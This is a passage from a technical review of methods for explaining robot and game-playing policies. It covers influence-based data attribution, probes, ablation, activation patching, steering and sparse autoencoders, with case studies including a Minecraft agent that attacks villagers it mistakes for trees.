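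Ψ(ξ) = average over rollouts τ of [ (R(τ) / T) · Σ Σ Ψₐ ]

R(τ) is 1 if the rollout succeeded and −1 if it failed, and T is the number of steps. Ψₐ is the influence of one demonstration step on the log-probability of one rollout action. The two sums cover every pair of demonstration step and rollout action.

A demonstration's score therefore rises if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely and falls if it made those in failed rollouts more likely. Suppose that, after dividing by T, a demonstration's total influence is 1 on one successful rollout, 0.5 on another and 3 on a failed one. Its score is (1 + 0.5 − 3) / 3 = −0.5, so removing it should improve the policy.

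The ranking doesn't need many rollouts. It stabilised after 25 to 50 in two simulated tasks with human demonstrations, and after 50 to 100 in a harder two-armed task.

Diffusion policies require another approximation, because the probability they assign to an action is hard to calculate. Agia and colleagues used the squared size of the noise that the network predicts instead of the more obvious replacement, the training loss. With the training loss, the most influential examples rarely resembled the rollout. Earlier work on image generators had also found that the squared size of the predicted noise tracks the real effects of removing data better than the loss does. However, the resulting score is harder to interpret, because it does not directly measure how a demonstration changed the probability of an action.

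### The bookshelf experiment

Agia and colleagues used CUPID to investigate a shortcut they had built into the data. A real robot arm had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it out horizontally or, if another book was stacked on top, vertically. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but each motion occurred more often with a particular background colour. All the tests used a white background, which had usually appeared with horizontal pulling in the demonstrations.

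The original policy succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. It often pulled horizontally when a book was stacked on top, and that book fell. CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulling in front of a white background. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrained the policy, its success rate rose to 84%.

A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful rollouts from those in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations that look most like success. According to Agia and colleagues, it attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, instead of the white background. That mistake would tend to remove demonstrations of vertical pulling, which the policy needed most. CUPID avoided it by identifying the demonstrations that had made the wrong action more likely, rather than those that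 resembled the failures.

The improvement from 11 to 21 successes out of 25 is hard to attribute to chance. It is also good evidence of why the policy acted as it did, because weakening the link between the colour and the motion changed the robot's behaviour. But CUPID only gave each demonstration a number. The researchers could summarise the low-scoring demonstrations as "horizontal pulling, white background" because they had set up both factors and knew how each demonstration combined them.

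In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one-third lifted it into position. The researchers then secretly shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably, and the original policy, which always slid the bin, failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Demo-SCORE couldn't work here because it needs some successes to compare with the failures.

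The most useful demonstrations weren't always the ones people rated highest. On three simulated tasks with quality labels, another method selected data with higher ratings, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. The share of redundant demonstrations also varied a lot between tasks. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for a simple lifting task, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on a task that required fitting a nut over a peg.

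### Larger datasets and larger policies

Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, start from a small number of demonstrations of a new task and look for helpful additions in a large existing collection. They assume that each example *i* adds a fixed amount τᵢ to the policy's performance. One version of the method trains policies on random subsets Dⱼ, measures the performance Mⱼ of each, and chooses the amounts that minimise

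Σⱼ ( Σ_{i in Dⱼ} τᵢ − Mⱼ )²

This is the calculation that gave 6.5, 1.5 and −0.5 for the blocks A, B and C. It required 10,000 policies on MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks. This was practical because the policies were very small networks and the researchers could reuse them for every task.

For larger policies, DataMIL works backwards through the last part of training to compute how each example's weight affected the result. This is three to five times slower than ordinary training, but it doesn't require training thousands of policies.

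DataMIL also avoids rollouts by measuring performance as the error on held-out demonstrations of the new task. Dass and colleagues acknowledge that this error is often a noisy guide to success. But in four MetaWorld tasks, selecting data by this error worked only slightly worse than selecting it by rollout success.

*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes CUPID's approach fast enough for VLAs with billions of weights. It compresses each layer's gradient before computing it in full and keeps only the most important directions of the approximate Hessian. On 50 tasks totalling 560,500 recorded steps, this cut the computation from about 8,054.6 GPU-hours to 25.7.

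Filtering demonstrations by a single ranking across 50 tasks could remove most of the data for some of them. ATHENA therefore ranks each demonstration twice, once by its influence on its own task and once by its influence on all the others. It converts both ranks to scores between 0 and 1 and multiplies them, so a demonstration near the bottom of either ranking gets a low score.

| | DataMIL | ATHENA |
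|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Add old data to a new task | Trim the data for many tasks |
| Measure of performance | Error on held-out demonstrations | Success in rollouts |
| Largest test | About 300,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment | 2,500 simulated demonstrations of 50 tasks |
| Computation | 3–4 days on four GPUs | 25.7 GPU-hours, plus rollouts |
| Real-robot success | 61.0%, against 40.0% for the best alternative | 68.0% with two-thirds of the data, against 60.0% with all of it |

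ATHENA's main result in simulation was that training on a selected half of the demonstrations worked about as well as training on all of them. The VLA π0 succeeded in 43.36% of attempts with the selected half and 43.42% with the full set. With randomised scenes, the selected half did slightly better, at 17.30% against 15.44%. The real-robot comparison is clearer because removing a third of the data at random lowered success from 60.0% to 50.0%.

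Xu and colleagues also trained a different model, π0.5, on data they had selected for π0. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth raised its success rate from 57.00% to 67.30%. As with R2RISE's maps, this suggests that the scores partly reflect the demonstrations themselves rather than one particular policy. The scores are therefore more useful for cleaning data, but less specific as explanations of a particular network.

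### Does estimated influence match real retraining?

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the standard check, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data. They add up the estimated influences of the examples in each subset, then compare the order of these totals with the order of the models' actual outputs. A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

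The robot studies mostly report a less direct measure, the policy's performance after training on the selected data. This shows whether a ranking is useful, but a useful ranking may still be wrong about many individual demonstrations.

These estimates are likely to contain errors. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Retraining is also partly random, so removing one example has no single true effect. Basu and colleagues, as summarised in *IMU* (2025), found that influence estimates in deep networks often fail to predict the effects of retraining and depend heavily on factors such as the network's depth and width.

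Sindlinger and colleagues trained two language models on the same text, but for one of them they removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern. They then kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. The removed sentences must have mattered for these cases, so they should rank among the most influential training sentences.

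For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. Most of the other influential sentences were related to the test case in some way. In one test of facts about two things, such as Paris and France, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of them.

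These were small language models, not robot policies, but the same kind of error would matter for a robot. The demonstrations behind a grasp might share the table or the lighting with the current scene without showing the grasp itself.

Independent results for robots are also mixed. Dass and colleagues reported an average success rate of 37.8% on ten LIBERO tasks with DataMIL's selections, against 27.7% with all the data. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, tested DataMIL on the same tasks with the same kind of policy and got 30.8%, against 30.9% for a random selection. The method from *Quality over Quantity* reached 29.8%. Jeong and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they made one selection for all ten tasks, whereas Dass and colleagues selected data for each task separately. Even so, the benefit seems to depend a lot on the set-up.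 Jeong and colleagues add that the selections change with the random seed of the training run, which is a serious weakness if they are used as explanations.

All these methods also have trouble with redundant demonstrations. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *TUCO* that ranking demonstrations one at a time can select several that do the same job. Suppose there are four successful rollouts. Demonstrations 1 and 2 each have an influence of 1 on the first two rollouts and none on the others, while demonstration 3 has an influence of 1 on the last two and none on the first two. All three have a total influence of 2, so CUPID ranks them equally, but 1 and 3 together support all four rollouts, while 1 and 2 support only half. TUCO keeps the influence on each rollout separate and favours demonstrations that add something new.

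### What a person can learn from the list

Dass and colleagues found that the examples DataMIL ranked highest and lowest usually looked alike and often came from the same robot or dataset. Someone who watched both groups might not see why one helped and the other did harm.

A formula from Jeong and colleagues helps to explain this. If the policy's last layer simply computes weighted sums, and the Hessian is left out, the influence of a candidate example *z* on a target example zⱼ depends on

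κ(sⱼ, s) · cos(eⱼ, e) · ‖eⱼ‖ · ‖e‖

Here κ measures how similarly the policy represents the two situations. Each *e* is an error, the demonstrated action minus the policy's action. The cosine is 1 if the two errors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the policy moves the gripper 2 cm to the right in three nearly identical scenes. In the target demonstration the operator moved it 3 cm, so the error (operator minus policy) is +1 cm. In one candidate demonstration the operator moved it 4 cm, an error of +2 cm, and in another 1 cm, an error of −1 cm. Training on the 4 cm example pushes the policy towards the target, and training on the 1 cm example pushes it away. Both examples have a large influence because the scenes are so similar, but the influences have opposite signs because the actions differ, and the actions are hard to judge from the pictures.

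A list of influential demonstrations can still be a good source of hypotheses, because an engineer doesn't have to suspect a particular feature beforehand. If the demonstrations behind a failure nearly all have a white background, the engineer can change the background and see whether the robot behaves differently. This might help engineers find shortcuts in large collections such as Open X-Embodiment. Agia and colleagues leave interpreting influential demonstrations to future work, and Zheng and colleagues caution against treating the patterns in important frames as a general explanation of a policy.

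The list also can't separate features that always occur together. For the driving policy that brakes when its dashboard light is on, the most influential frames would probably come from moments when the driver was braking for a pedestrian. Nearly all would show both the pedestrian and the light. A person watching those recordings would most likely conclude that the policy had learned to brake for pedestrians.

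## Reading and changing the network's internal activity

Researchers might be able to tell from the network's calculations whether the braking policy responds to the pedestrian or to the dashboard light, which they can't tell from the demonstrations. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into the next. Researchers can record the activations while a policy runs to find out what information they contain. To find out whether the policy uses that information, they have to change the activations and see whether the action changes too.

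### Probes and ablation

A linear probe is a small model that tries to read a fact about the situation from the activations of one layer. If *h* is the list of activations, a probe for the height of the gripper computes

height ≈ w · h + b

where regression on recorded examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the layer contains the height in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

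A policy may not use information that a probe can detect in its activations. Suppose one activation in the braking policy is 1 when there is a pedestrian and another is 1 when the light is on, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 5. A probe would detect pedestrians perfectly, even though pedestrians have no effect on the brakes.

Grant and colleagues trained a probe to identify, from the activations of the VLA π0.5, what kind of instruction it had received, such as normal, empty or negated. The probe was 99.3% accurate. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts, compared with 26 of 30 when they gave it the ordinary instruction.

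Ablation tests whether a policy needs an activation, by setting it to zero or to its average value and measuring how the output changes. A large change shows that the activation matters in that situation. No change is harder to interpret, because another activation may carry the same information.

Large ablations have the opposite problem. When Grant and colleagues set the whole output of any one layer of the VLA X-VLA to zero, its success rate fell to 0% on every group of LIBERO tasks. But a layer's output includes what earlier layers have passed on, so zeroing it erases far more than the layer's own contribution. A smaller VLA, SmolVLA, still succeeded in 19.2% to 76.5% of rollouts, depending on the group of tasks, when they zeroed a layer in the part that generates its movements. The comparison isn't quite fair, because of how SmolVLA's code is written: the researchers removed only what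 one component of the layer added.

### Patching, steering and sparse autoencoders

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. It needs a clean input and a corrupted one that differ in a single respect, such as the instructions "move the left plate" and "move the right plate". Researchers run the network on both and store the activations. They then run the corrupted input again, but insert the clean activations at one layer. The effect of that layer, ℓ, is

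effect(ℓ) = M(corrupted input, clean activations at ℓ) − M(corrupted input)

where M is some measure of the output, such as the error in the action. If the error is 0.1 on the clean input, 0.5 on the corrupted one and 0.2 after patching, the effect is −0.3. The patched activations then account for three-quarters of the damage.

Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction while the policy runs. One method is to record activations with and without some object in view, subtract one set from the other, and add a multiple of the difference. If the behaviour changes as expected, that direction can influence the policy, but the policy may not normally rely on it.

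Single activations are often hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations *h* as a list *z* in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

Here W is a table of weights and *b* is an offset. TopK keeps only the largest entries, 64 of them in Grant and colleagues' version, and sets the rest to zero. Training brings ĥ as close to *h* as possible. Each entry of *z* is called a feature, and researchers guess its meaning from the moments when it is active. To test the guess, they change the feature, which turns *z* into z′, and add only the resulting difference to the network:

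h′ = h + Wᵀ(z′ − z)

This keeps whatever part of *h* the autoencoder failed to capture.

A feature can match a concept perfectly without being necessary for the policy to succeed. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues found single features that separated tasks involving a concept such as "open" from all other tasks with 100% accuracy. But on LIBERO's object tasks, removing features chosen for matching a concept left the success rate at 93%. Removing features that tracked the movement commands lowered it by 14 percentage points.

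### A Minecraft agent that attacks a villager

VPT is an agent that plays Minecraft from the screen image, using the same keyboard and mouse actions as a person. It first learned by behaviour cloning from 70,000 hours of videos of human play, labelled with automatically estimated actions. It was then trained by reinforcement learning for more than 230,000 in-game hours to make a diamond pickaxe. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines the resulting agent.

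VPT's memory holds only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, but making the pickaxe takes three to ten minutes. To learn how VPT keeps track of what it is doing, Jucys and colleagues plotted the attention weights of its 64 attention heads. The last three or four frames were always among those with the highest weights. Some heads also kept a high weight on certain older key-frames, such as the moment a block broke or a message announced a new tool. The researchers suggest that the agent uses these key-frames to identify which stage of the task it has reached, but they call this speculative.

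Part of the attention pattern does not depend on what is on the screen. One head attended to every fourth frame even when the researchers showed the agent the same image 1,000 times.

When its memory was wiped at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything. The agent therefore needs its memory, but this experiment removed all past frames at once. Removing only the key-frames would better test the suggested explanation.

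The researchers then used what they knew about misleading features in image recognition to try to mislead VPT. They replaced the trunk of a tree with a villager in brown clothes and used invisible barriers to keep the villager under the leaves. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches. In ordinary villages, it also sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but it stopped after they ran away.

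Two observations support the idea that VPT treats the villager as a tree trunk. In one episode, VPT attacked the villager and then opened its own empty inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree. Saliency maps, made with two gradient methods that passed the usual sanity checks, were also brighter on a distant tree's leaves than on its trunk. That would explain why leaves above a brown shape were enough to trigger an attack, but the maps don't show which property of the villager mattered. Comparing attack rates for a villager without leaves above it, or one in different clothes, would help to find out.

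Jucys and colleagues also searched for the internal activity behind the attack. They recorded a 300-frame episode in which the agent ran to the villager, punched for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above. The 64 attention heads have 128 outputs each, or 8,192 in total. For every frame, the researchers set these outputs to zero one at a time and measured how the action probabilities changed.

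Ablating a single output changed the action only when the agent was undecided, and made no meaningful difference when it was nearly certain to attack or not to attack. Log-probabilities gave almost the same result, so this isn't just because probabilities near 0% and 100% are hard to move. Many outputs probably support a confident decision together, so losing one hardly matters. The experiment is therefore least informative about the moments when the agent was most certain that it should punch the villager.

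Steering had a stronger but cruder effect. The researchers recorded activations in front of a tree, subtracted activations recorded in an empty field, and added three times the difference to an early layer. The agent then kept punching the air with no tree nearby. When they subtracted this amount instead, the agent stopped punching a tree in front of it. But the agent steered towards attacking could also no longer do tasks it could do before, so the added activations changed more than its response to trees.

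The villager attacks are a clear case of a policy responding to the wrong thing, but it is unclear whether the fault came from the human recordings. Players chop a lot of brown trunks under green leaves, so behaviour cloning could have created the shortcut. Reinforcement learning also rewarded the agent for gathering wood, so it may have created or strengthened the shortcut. Jucys and colleagues tested the agent only after both stages. Running the same scene with the version from before reinforcement learning would show whether the fault was already there.

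They also examined only one trained copy of VPT, and acknowledge that retraining with a different random seed might produce an agent that behaves differently. In a brief check, STEVE-1, a related agent that follows written instructions, spent several minutes destroying a village house when given the command "chop trees". So this kind of mistake may be common, though attacking a house is a different error from attacking a villager.

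### Replaying one task's activations during another

Grant and colleagues used a form of activation patching on robot policies to find out whether a VLA moves to the object in its instruction or follows a path to a location. π0.5 has a vision-language part, which processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert, an 18-layer network that generates 50 actions at a time. The researchers recorded the expert's activations during a successful rollout of task A. Then they gave the policy the scene and instruction for task B, and at every step *t* they overwrote the activations in the expert's last two layers:

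H(task B, step t) ← H(task A, step t)

They reasoned that a policy with a concept of the task would apply it to the new scene, while one that had learned coordinates would repeat the path from task A.

To measure the result, they compared the direction of the robot's action with the actions from ordinary rollouts of the two tasks:

Δ = cos(action, action in A) − cos(action, action in B)

The override rate is the share of cases in which Δ is above 0.05, excluding near-ties (Δ between −0.05 and 0.05). Grant and colleagues define it over time steps but report it over rollouts. Suppose task A requires moving right and task B requires moving forward. If the robot moves 0.8 cm right and 0.6 cm forward, the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so Δ is 0.2. This counts as an override even though the movement is 37 degrees away from task A's.

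| Model | Override rate, near-ties excluded | Override rate, near-ties included | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Excluding near-ties makes no difference for π0.5, because only 0.3% of its steps were near-ties. For X-VLA, 60% were. The table's 52.8% for X-VLA uses the gripper's velocity instead of the action, and with the original measure the rate including ties is only 39.5%. The drop for GR00T N1.5 comes mostly from the same change of measure, since 5.6% of its results were near-ties. GR00T N1.5's high rate on one measure and low rate on the other suggest that the patched activations stopped it from doing task B without reliably making it do task A.

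SmolVLA's 52.1% override rate combines experiments that patched different parts of the model. The rate was 78.6% for the action expert and 25.6% for the vision-language part. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, in which layers that use the images and instruction alternate with layers that process only the actions. The resistance could also come from the weaker intervention that SmolVLA's code required.

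They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e robot arm, using two tasks (putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks). When the instruction was to put the toy in the bowl, patching in activations from the block-stacking task made the arm stack blocks in all 26 rollouts. Patching in the other direction made it do the toy task in 18 of 26 rollouts, and in the other 8 it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without patching, the arm never did the wrong task.

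In one test, the researchers moved the object for task A by 10–15 cm before replaying the activations. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its fingers without gripping anything. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

### Did π0.5 learn coordinates?

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies learned movements tied to positions in the workspace. One objection is that overwriting activations might by itself produce strange behaviour. The patched activations were unusual for the scene: at one of the two layers, only 0.4% of them fell within the range that covers 95% of ordinary activations.

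To test this, the researchers inserted random activations of the same overall size. The robot's actions were closer to task A's in 45.5% of 200 simulated rollouts, which is about chance. On the real arm, random activations produced task A in 1 of 48 rollouts. Producing task A therefore depends on the content of the activations, not only their size.

A more serious objection is that the experiment amounts to playing back a recording. Like a diffusion policy, the action expert turns random numbers ε into an action by adding a series of corrections. During the recorded rollout,

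action in A = ε_A + corrections

When the last two layers hold the recorded activations, the corrections are the same whatever the camera sees. The patched policy therefore produces

ε_B + corrections = action in A + (ε_B − ε_A)

If the random numbers also match, the result is exactly the recorded action. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. On the real arm, they reused the recorded random numbers because mismatched ones had caused problems there.

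Any policy of this design would behave the same way, even one that always located the object correctly and computed how to reach it. Those computations would be complete before the last two layers, so replaying those layers would send the arm to the object's old position. The 50 out of 50 result shows that these layers hold a particular movement, but not how the policy arrived at it.

Several other results fit this simpler explanation. The override rate was 54 out of 54 whether π0.5 was trained on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that a shortage of demonstrations doesn't cause the reliance on coordinates, but a playback would give the same result with any amount of training data.

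Another experiment mixed the recorded activations with the live ones. When recorded activations made up a quarter of the mix at each layer, 4 of 35 rollouts resembled task A more than task B. When they made up half, 34 of 35 did. The mixing happened at two layers, so if the last layer mostly passes on what it receives, the final activations were about 44% recorded (1 − 0.75²) in the first case and 75% in the second. On that assumption, the robot usually followed whichever task contributed more to the final activations, which would explain the sharp change between the two settings.

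The override rate also overstates how closely the robot follows task A's path. Shuffling the order of the recorded steps still gave an override rate of 87.0% in one test. In a comparison of whole path shapes, 87.0% of 338 rollouts were closer to task A, but on the long tasks only 45.8% were.

Rollouts without patching, in which nobody changed the policy's activations, give more useful but mixed evidence. On the real arm, π0.5 reached for the object in its new position, so it was using the cameras to find it. In simulation, its low LIBERO-PRO scores with moved objects suggest otherwise. So do its results on a long LIBERO task, where it failed from all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive group but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the groups on either side. Such narrow failures suggest that the policy depends on specific arrangements of objects, though they don't prove that it stores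 coordinates. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the movements might instead be tied to positions relative to the rest of the scene, which they could test by shifting the whole scene together.

In another experiment, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and patched an early layer of π0.5's vision-language part only where the instruction's words had been, so the policy could still use what it saw. With activations recorded under the real instruction, π0.5 did the chosen task in 137 of 150 rollouts, compared with 12 without the patch. Adding a single direction to the activations worked in 113 rollouts, while a random direction worked in 6 and the patch for another task in 2.

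This is good evidence that π0.5 has an internal signal for which task to do, and that it uses it. The signal might still represent a location rather than an object, because the researchers recorded it in the same scene where they patched it in. Moving the object before applying the patch would help distinguish the two.

### Steering a robot with words

Before becoming a robot policy, a VLA's vision-language part learns from text and images. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked whether the concepts from that earlier training still affect how the robot moves. They studied the feed-forward block, a component of every layer whose output is a weighted sum:

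output = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

Each wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, and the activation fᵢ(x) determines how much of it to add for the input *x*. The same calculation that turns a language model's final activations into words can turn each wᵢ into a ranking of words. If words such as "slow" rank near the top, a researcher can set fᵢ(x) to a constant and see whether the robot slows down.

The earlier concepts mostly remained after robot training. Häon and colleagues randomly sampled these lists from the VLA π0 and from the model it was built on, and found recognisable patterns in the top words at similar rates in both. The tokens that stand for robot actions appeared in every layer, most often in the last.

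In simulation, OpenVLA attempted ten long LIBERO tasks. Activating groups of "fast" lists made the gripper move 27.73% further on average than activating "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from negligible to large depending on the settings. Activating groups linked to "up" had almost no effect in the early layers and a much larger effect in the late layers.

The researchers also trained a version of π0 on a real arm, using demonstrations that varied in height or speed, which the instructions didn't mention. Activating "low" lists produced the lowest paths, and activating "slow" lists produced the smallest movements. "High" and "fast" lists made little difference compared with no steering, perhaps because the robot already moved high and fast by default. Random lists had little effect, and adding the words to the instruction worked less well than steering.

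Each real-robot comparison used only ten rollouts. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered policy's actions, while the researchers calculated what each steered version would have done at the same moments. Steering shortened the proposed movements, but the test did not measure whether a steered robot would finish the task more slowly.

Steering also can't show that the policy learned the demonstrator's reasons. A person may have lifted the toy low because it was heavy or because there was no obstacle. The "low" activations can lower the arm even if the policy doesn't use them when the toy is heavy or the path is clear. A better test would be to record whether they become active without steering in such scenes, and then suppress them.

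### Features tied to events

An SAE doesn't need word rankings, so it can find features that have no obvious name. But it is hard to choose which of thousands of features to test. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) selects features by linking them to events in the robot's movement.

The method first reduces the gripper's path to the fewest key points that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the real path. It then groups key points from different rollouts by what the camera shows, the state of the arm and how far the task has progressed. The groups often correspond to stages such as grasping or releasing an object. A feature scores highly if its activity spikes, rises or falls at these moments. The researchers then set the highest-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and run the robot.

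They compared these event features with features that were highly active throughout a task and with randomly chosen ones. The table shows average success rates in simulation.

| Part of the network | No change | Event features removed | Highly active features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
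| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, event features mattered more than the others, which supports the method. In π0.5's vision-language part, no single feature mattered much, perhaps because the information is spread over many. In its action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from working, so using timing to select features did not help. Jin and colleagues found that event features chosen for one task were about as important for other tasks, so they may represent general patterns of movement rather than a particular object or goal.

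Some changes affected how the robot did a task without making it fail. Increasing one π0.5 feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and it succeeded in all 30 rollouts. In another task, increasing a different feature by half added 7.2 cm, and the robot again succeeded in all 20 rollouts. But the first feature came from the random sample, so it hadn't been ranked as important.

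The researchers told π0.5, running on a real arm, to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing a feature in the expert's last layer kept the gripper further from the correct chips. They could not reliably make the arm choose the other colour, which would have been stronger evidence that the feature represented the target. The method derives events only from the gripper's path, so it would also miss anything that doesn't change that path, such as an object slipping.

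A more basic problem is that an autoencoder can reproduce the activations almost perfectly and still lose something the policy needs. Jin and colleagues' autoencoder captured 99.9% of the variation in layer 16 of OpenVLA, but when they replaced the original activations with its reconstruction, OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0%. The same replacement at the last layer gave a success rate of 34.8%. OpenVLA picks each number in an action from 256 fixed values, so a small error can change the choice, and the errors build up as the robot moves. π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, and its success rate stayed at 95% or higher at every layer they tested.

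Grant and colleagues found a similar loss in π0.5 when they averaged the activations over its 50 action positions before applying an autoencoder. The autoencoder captured over 95% of the variation, but π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The differences between positions made up little of the variation, yet the policy relied on them to distinguish reaching for an object from releasing it. Averaging hardly affected SmolVLA, and X-VLA did better with averaging (80.4%) than without it (50.6%). An autoencoder that works on one VLA may therefore not work on another.

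### What happens to the instruction

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) uses patching to trace how words affect the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers took 10,000 moments from demonstrations of long LIBERO tasks and altered the instructions by substituting synonyms, more general words, reversed directions (such as "right" for "left") or objects that weren't in the scene, or by removing the instruction.

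Testing every layer with activation patching takes many runs, so they mostly used a shortcut called attribution patching:

effect ≈ (clean activations − corrupted activations) · ∇M

Here ∇M is the gradient of the error with respect to the activations. As with gradient heatmaps, the estimate is reliable only if the error changes steadily between the two sets of activations.

According to these estimates, reversed directions had the largest effect in the early layers of both models. In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that wasn't there had little more effect than using a synonym, even though the missing object made the task impossible. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changes in verbs, and GR00T N1.7 to changes in nouns.

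The researchers then checked some layers with full activation patching. For GR00T N1.7, the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089, and for reversed directions the real effect had the opposite sign from the estimate. This casts doubt on the finding about verbs in π0.5 and on any other conclusion about π0.5 that depends on the shortcut.

A small change in the activations can have a large effect on the action. In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions barely changed the overall pattern of activations but had some of the largest estimated effects. A researcher who looked only for the biggest internal changes would have missed them.

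The study measures error against the demonstrator's original action. If "left" were changed to "right" in the instruction, the error would rise whether the policy correctly moved right or the new word merely disrupted its movement. The results therefore show that words influence the movement, but not that the policy responds to them correctly. The researchers didn't use the policies to control a robot, and suggest doing so as a next step.

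Grant and colleagues ran the policies and concluded that instructions matter only when the scene leaves the goal unclear, but SmolVLA was an exception. On LIBERO's object tasks, where OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 89.2% to 0% without one, and π0.5's fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. A differently trained copy of SmolVLA barely needed instructions on MetaWorld's easy tasks, succeeding in 82% of rollouts without them and 85% with them. The two copies share an architecture, so this difference suggests that the training data and the tasks also affect how much a policy depends on language.

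## Explanations in words and summaries, and whether they help people

A safety driver, or a person recording demonstrations, usually can't examine a network's activations. Some researchers therefore produce explanations in ordinary words, or short summaries of what a robot does over many rollouts. These are easier to read than a sparse autoencoder's features, but a fluent sentence is easy to believe even when it is false. An explanation or summary has to be true of the policy, and it should help the reader with a task, such as predicting the robot's next move or noticing a fault.

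### Turning a decision path into a sentence

A language model asked why a robot turned east can offer a sensible guess without any information about the robot's policy. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to prevent such guesses by fitting a decision tree to the policy with DAgger. To explain an action, they follow the tree from its first test to a leaf and write out the tests along that path. A language model then turns the path into a few sentences, using the action, a description of the environment and some example explanations.

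The researchers tested the method mainly in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the true reason for every action. Under the "Rescue" rules, an agent dealt with rubble and victims as it found them. Under the "Search" rules, it explored all the rooms first. In some states both sets of rules lead to the same move, and only the decision path distinguishes them. The Search path mostly tests whether rooms are unexplored, while the Rescue path tests for rubble.

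A human expert checked GPT-4's explanations for 20 of these ambiguous states under each set of rules. The table shows how often the explanations identified the right strategy.

| Information given to GPT-4 | Rescue agent | Search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was trying to rescue people, so its explanations were often right about the agent that behaved as expected and always wrong about the other. Providing the path corrected this, although GPT-4 still identified the Search agent's specific goal in only 35% of the ambiguous states.

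Explanations based on the path also contained far fewer invented facts. GPT-4 sometimes invented more when given recorded states and actions than when given no information about the agent's behaviour, apparently because it made fewer assumptions when it had less information.

The language model works from the tree, so it repeats any mistake in the tree. If the tree tests for a pedestrian where the network responds to the dashboard light, the explanation will be about the pedestrian. The method also needs a list of named features, so it can't yet handle camera images. Zhang and colleagues concede that the explanations aren't guaranteed to match the policy's real decision process, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

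### Concepts that a car has to use

Another approach makes the explanation part of the calculation. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) does this for a planner, the network that chooses a car's path. The researchers work at MIT and the self-driving company Motional, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

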